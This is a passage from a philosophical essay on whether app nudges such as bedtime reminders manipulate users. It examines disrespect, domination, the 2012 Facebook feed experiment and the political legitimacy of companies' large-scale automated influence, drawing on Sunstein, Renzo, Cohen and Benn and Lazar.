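Now suppose the influence itself makes people approve, so that the chance is 90% either way:

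0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5

Her approval is just as sincere as before, but it tells us nothing.

The bedtime prompts seem closer to the first case. The users wanted to sleep more before they got the app, and a reminder to go to bed doesn't obviously change what people think of reminders. Still, being well rested may make them more forgiving, and the people who disliked the app most have probably cancelled. The company would learn more by describing the method to people about to sign up and seeing how many accepted it. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is, and an app company, unusually, could actually make the disclosure.

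Critics can also be too quick to dismiss a user's endorsement. The encyclopedia describes a dispute about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who called several sales practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire suspected that they were inferring manipulation from choices they thought irrational, and she accused them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer". If a night-shift nurse has heard how the app works and says she is happy with it, a critic who thinks the app has shaped her opinion needs some evidence, such as a change in what she says she wants.

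### Disrespect

The furious user could accept that her autonomy is intact and still be angry that the company treated her disrespectfully. Benn and Lazar count such disrespect as a separate part of what makes manipulation wrong, and call it an affront to equal social relations.

Massimo Renzo, in work the encyclopedia describes, agrees with Buss that manipulators leave people able to respond to reasons. He thinks manipulation is disrespectful because the manipulator makes this deliberation part of his plan, as a means to his own ends. Renzo thinks this is true even of a manipulator who only wants to help you reach a goal of your own. Such a person doesn't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue the goal, so "I am still imposing my end on you".

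This seems too strong when somebody has asked for the help. A weightlifter who always gives up at the eighth repetition may hire a trainer to shout at him just before it. The trainer is acting on his client's will at its weakest point, but the client is paying him to do so. Prior consent can therefore remove the disrespect completely, even though the method stays the same. The quiet app's users hired the company for a similar purpose, but unlike the weightlifter, who expects the shouting, they didn't know that anyone was studying the moments when they gave in.

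In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation need not be disrespectful. One of his arguments is that we often need it to show respect, as when we are polite or protect someone's privacy. For example, if the host at the dinner party told her guest that she had seated him there because he was shy, she would embarrass him and undo her own kindness, so her silence is tactful.

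The app company could have explained the timing at sign-up without embarrassing anybody. If it kept quiet because it expected people to object, it decided for them what they ought to accept. That was disrespectful even if hardly anyone would have objected. If the staff never thought of mentioning it, they were careless, which is a lesser fault.

According to Sunstein, people who discover that somebody has manipulated them tend to feel betrayed or used, and ask why they weren't allowed to decide for themselves. The furious user is asking the same question, and the fact that other users don't mind doesn't settle it for her. Even for those other users, approving afterwards is more like forgiving than giving permission. If a neighbour borrows your bicycle without asking and you later tell him you don't mind, he should still have asked, even though he no longer has to explain himself.

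A close friend might not need to ask. Greenspan, who thinks the terms of a relationship matter, suggests that autonomy is less central in small personal relationships, although it still sets important limits. A husband who waits until his wife's programme has ended before he mentions the time acts on the same knowledge as the quiet app. She would probably call him considerate, but she also knows him well enough to guess what he is doing, and she can tease him about it or do the same to him.

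The quiet app is open to the charge of disrespect, but the open app largely isn't, since its makers told people about the timing, even if not very prominently. Because the quiet app's users wanted the result and could leave whenever they liked, the wrong is small, and the company could probably put it right with an apology and a settings page.

### Domination

A user who accepted the apology might still worry about what the company could do next with its records. This worry is about domination, because it concerns a power the company has not used. The usual example is a slave whose master happens to be kind. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave can live as he likes only as long as the master allows it.

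Sunstein recounts a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts themselves, and the same happened with negative posts. Sunstein says the experiment caused wide alarm because people immediately saw that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings if it wanted to. That implication also concerned users outside the experiment. If Facebook had only hidden gloomy posts and made everyone slightly more cheerful, its power over them would have been the same.

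Benefit doesn't remove domination, and neither does later approval, since a slave may be fond of his master and still be dominated. Consent beforehand helps only if something limits the power it grants. A patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic gives other people complete control over her body, but only for a few hours and under laws and professional rules that the surgeon can't change. A user who agrees to terms that the company can change at any time sets no such limits on its power.

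It is less clear that domination violates anyone's agency. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and moral responsibility. Such views might explain why we would feel differently about a storm that cut off the electricity at 10:50, even though the storm would also send the user to bed. But they are responses to cases in which a manipulator has actually interfered, and people can be dominated without interference.

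A person can still form aims and act on them when someone else has power over him but doesn't use it. But a slave's agency suffers even if his master never uses that power, because he has to keep his master in a good mood and avoids anything that might displease him. Users of a bedtime app, by contrast, don't have to please it. They lack security against a future wrong, and can reasonably complain about that, but the company has not yet interfered with their agency merely by having the power to do so.

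The quiet app's users can cancel with one tap, but they don't know when they have a reason to, which makes cancellation a weaker check on the company. It could at any time start using the same records to offer people upgrades at one in the morning. The open app's settings page protects its users better, but the company writes that page and could change its method without telling them.

In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, Sunstein (2025) says that a convincing ethical objection to a nudge is less likely when its ends are legitimate and the nudge is fully transparent and subject to public scrutiny. The open app has a legitimate end and is fairly transparent. It would meet the last condition if outsiders, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, could inspect what the company does with its records. Such inspection may seem excessive for an app that can only get people to bed a little earlier,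 but much more reasonable for an assistant that people consult about their jobs, their marriages and how to vote.

### Power over many people

Suppose the open app's makers ask for consent at sign-up, remind people of it every few months and let an auditor check their records. A hundred million people use the app, and on average they go to bed ten minutes earlier. The company now shifts nearly 17 million hours every night from television, conversation and work to sleep. Each user agreed to the change in her own bedtime, but nobody asked the public whether one company should have so much influence over when people go to bed.

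Benn and Lazar think the deeper fault of automated influence is this kind of power. They distinguish claims that a person can make on her own authority from matters that people have to settle together. An enslaved person, for example, has a claim to freedom whether or not anyone else supports it. But no individual has that kind of claim to a particular distribution of power, knowledge or resources, so a community has to decide which distribution it wants.

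Benn and Lazar argue that because the power of companies that influence people automatically grew out of private business, its only claim to legitimacy is the consent of the people it affects. They think individual consent does little to make this power legitimate. Each user can agree only for herself, but the models companies train on her data also influence other people. Users also can't easily judge what they are agreeing to, because the companies know how well their influence works and the public doesn't. Benn and Lazar compare this to a water supply that might be turning people into robots controlled by somebody else, where only one private company can test the water and it doesn't share the results.

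Even if this objection is sound, the problem seems to be political rather than a violation of anyone's agency. The two can occur separately. An app with four hundred users may treat all of them with some disrespect, though its makers have too little power to concern a legislature. The popular app, with its consent forms and auditor, may treat every user with full respect and still give its makers power that no public body has authorised. A well-informed, contented user of that app would be puzzled to hear that the company had violated her agency, though she might agree that she and her fellow citizens should have some say over the company.

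One could reply that agency includes what people can do together. Benn and Lazar say that in our digital lives we can't achieve anything close to the collective autonomy that self-governing political communities aim for. A public that can't decide how search engines and news feeds should work lacks an important ability, but each of its members may still be perfectly able to run her own life. A public can also lack this ability without anyone having violated its agency. According to Benn and Lazar, the present arrangement arose from many people's largely uncoordinated choices.

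In *On Manipulation in Politics*, Cohen (2025) extends his defence of manipulation, arguing that some kinds of political manipulation are not bad or wrong at all and would still exist in a realistic utopia. Even if he is right, this doesn't address Benn and Lazar's complaint that technology companies use their power without having to answer to the public in any of the ways politicians do. A politician who plays on a crowd's feelings has opponents who can do the same, and she eventually has to face an election.

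Benn and Lazar don't claim to know who should hold this power. The usual solution is a central authority that holds everyone to common standards, but that authority would also need to be legitimate. They think giving national governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse than leaving it with the companies, because governments already have so much power over their citizens. They also think only the companies can currently make some of the necessary reforms, and only while they are large enough to hold off competitors who would start a race to the bottom. The makers of a bedtime app could perhaps answer the complaint by publishing their experiments and letting outsiders check them. For a company that also chooses the news its hundred million users see, publication would not be enough unless someone had the authority to act on the results.
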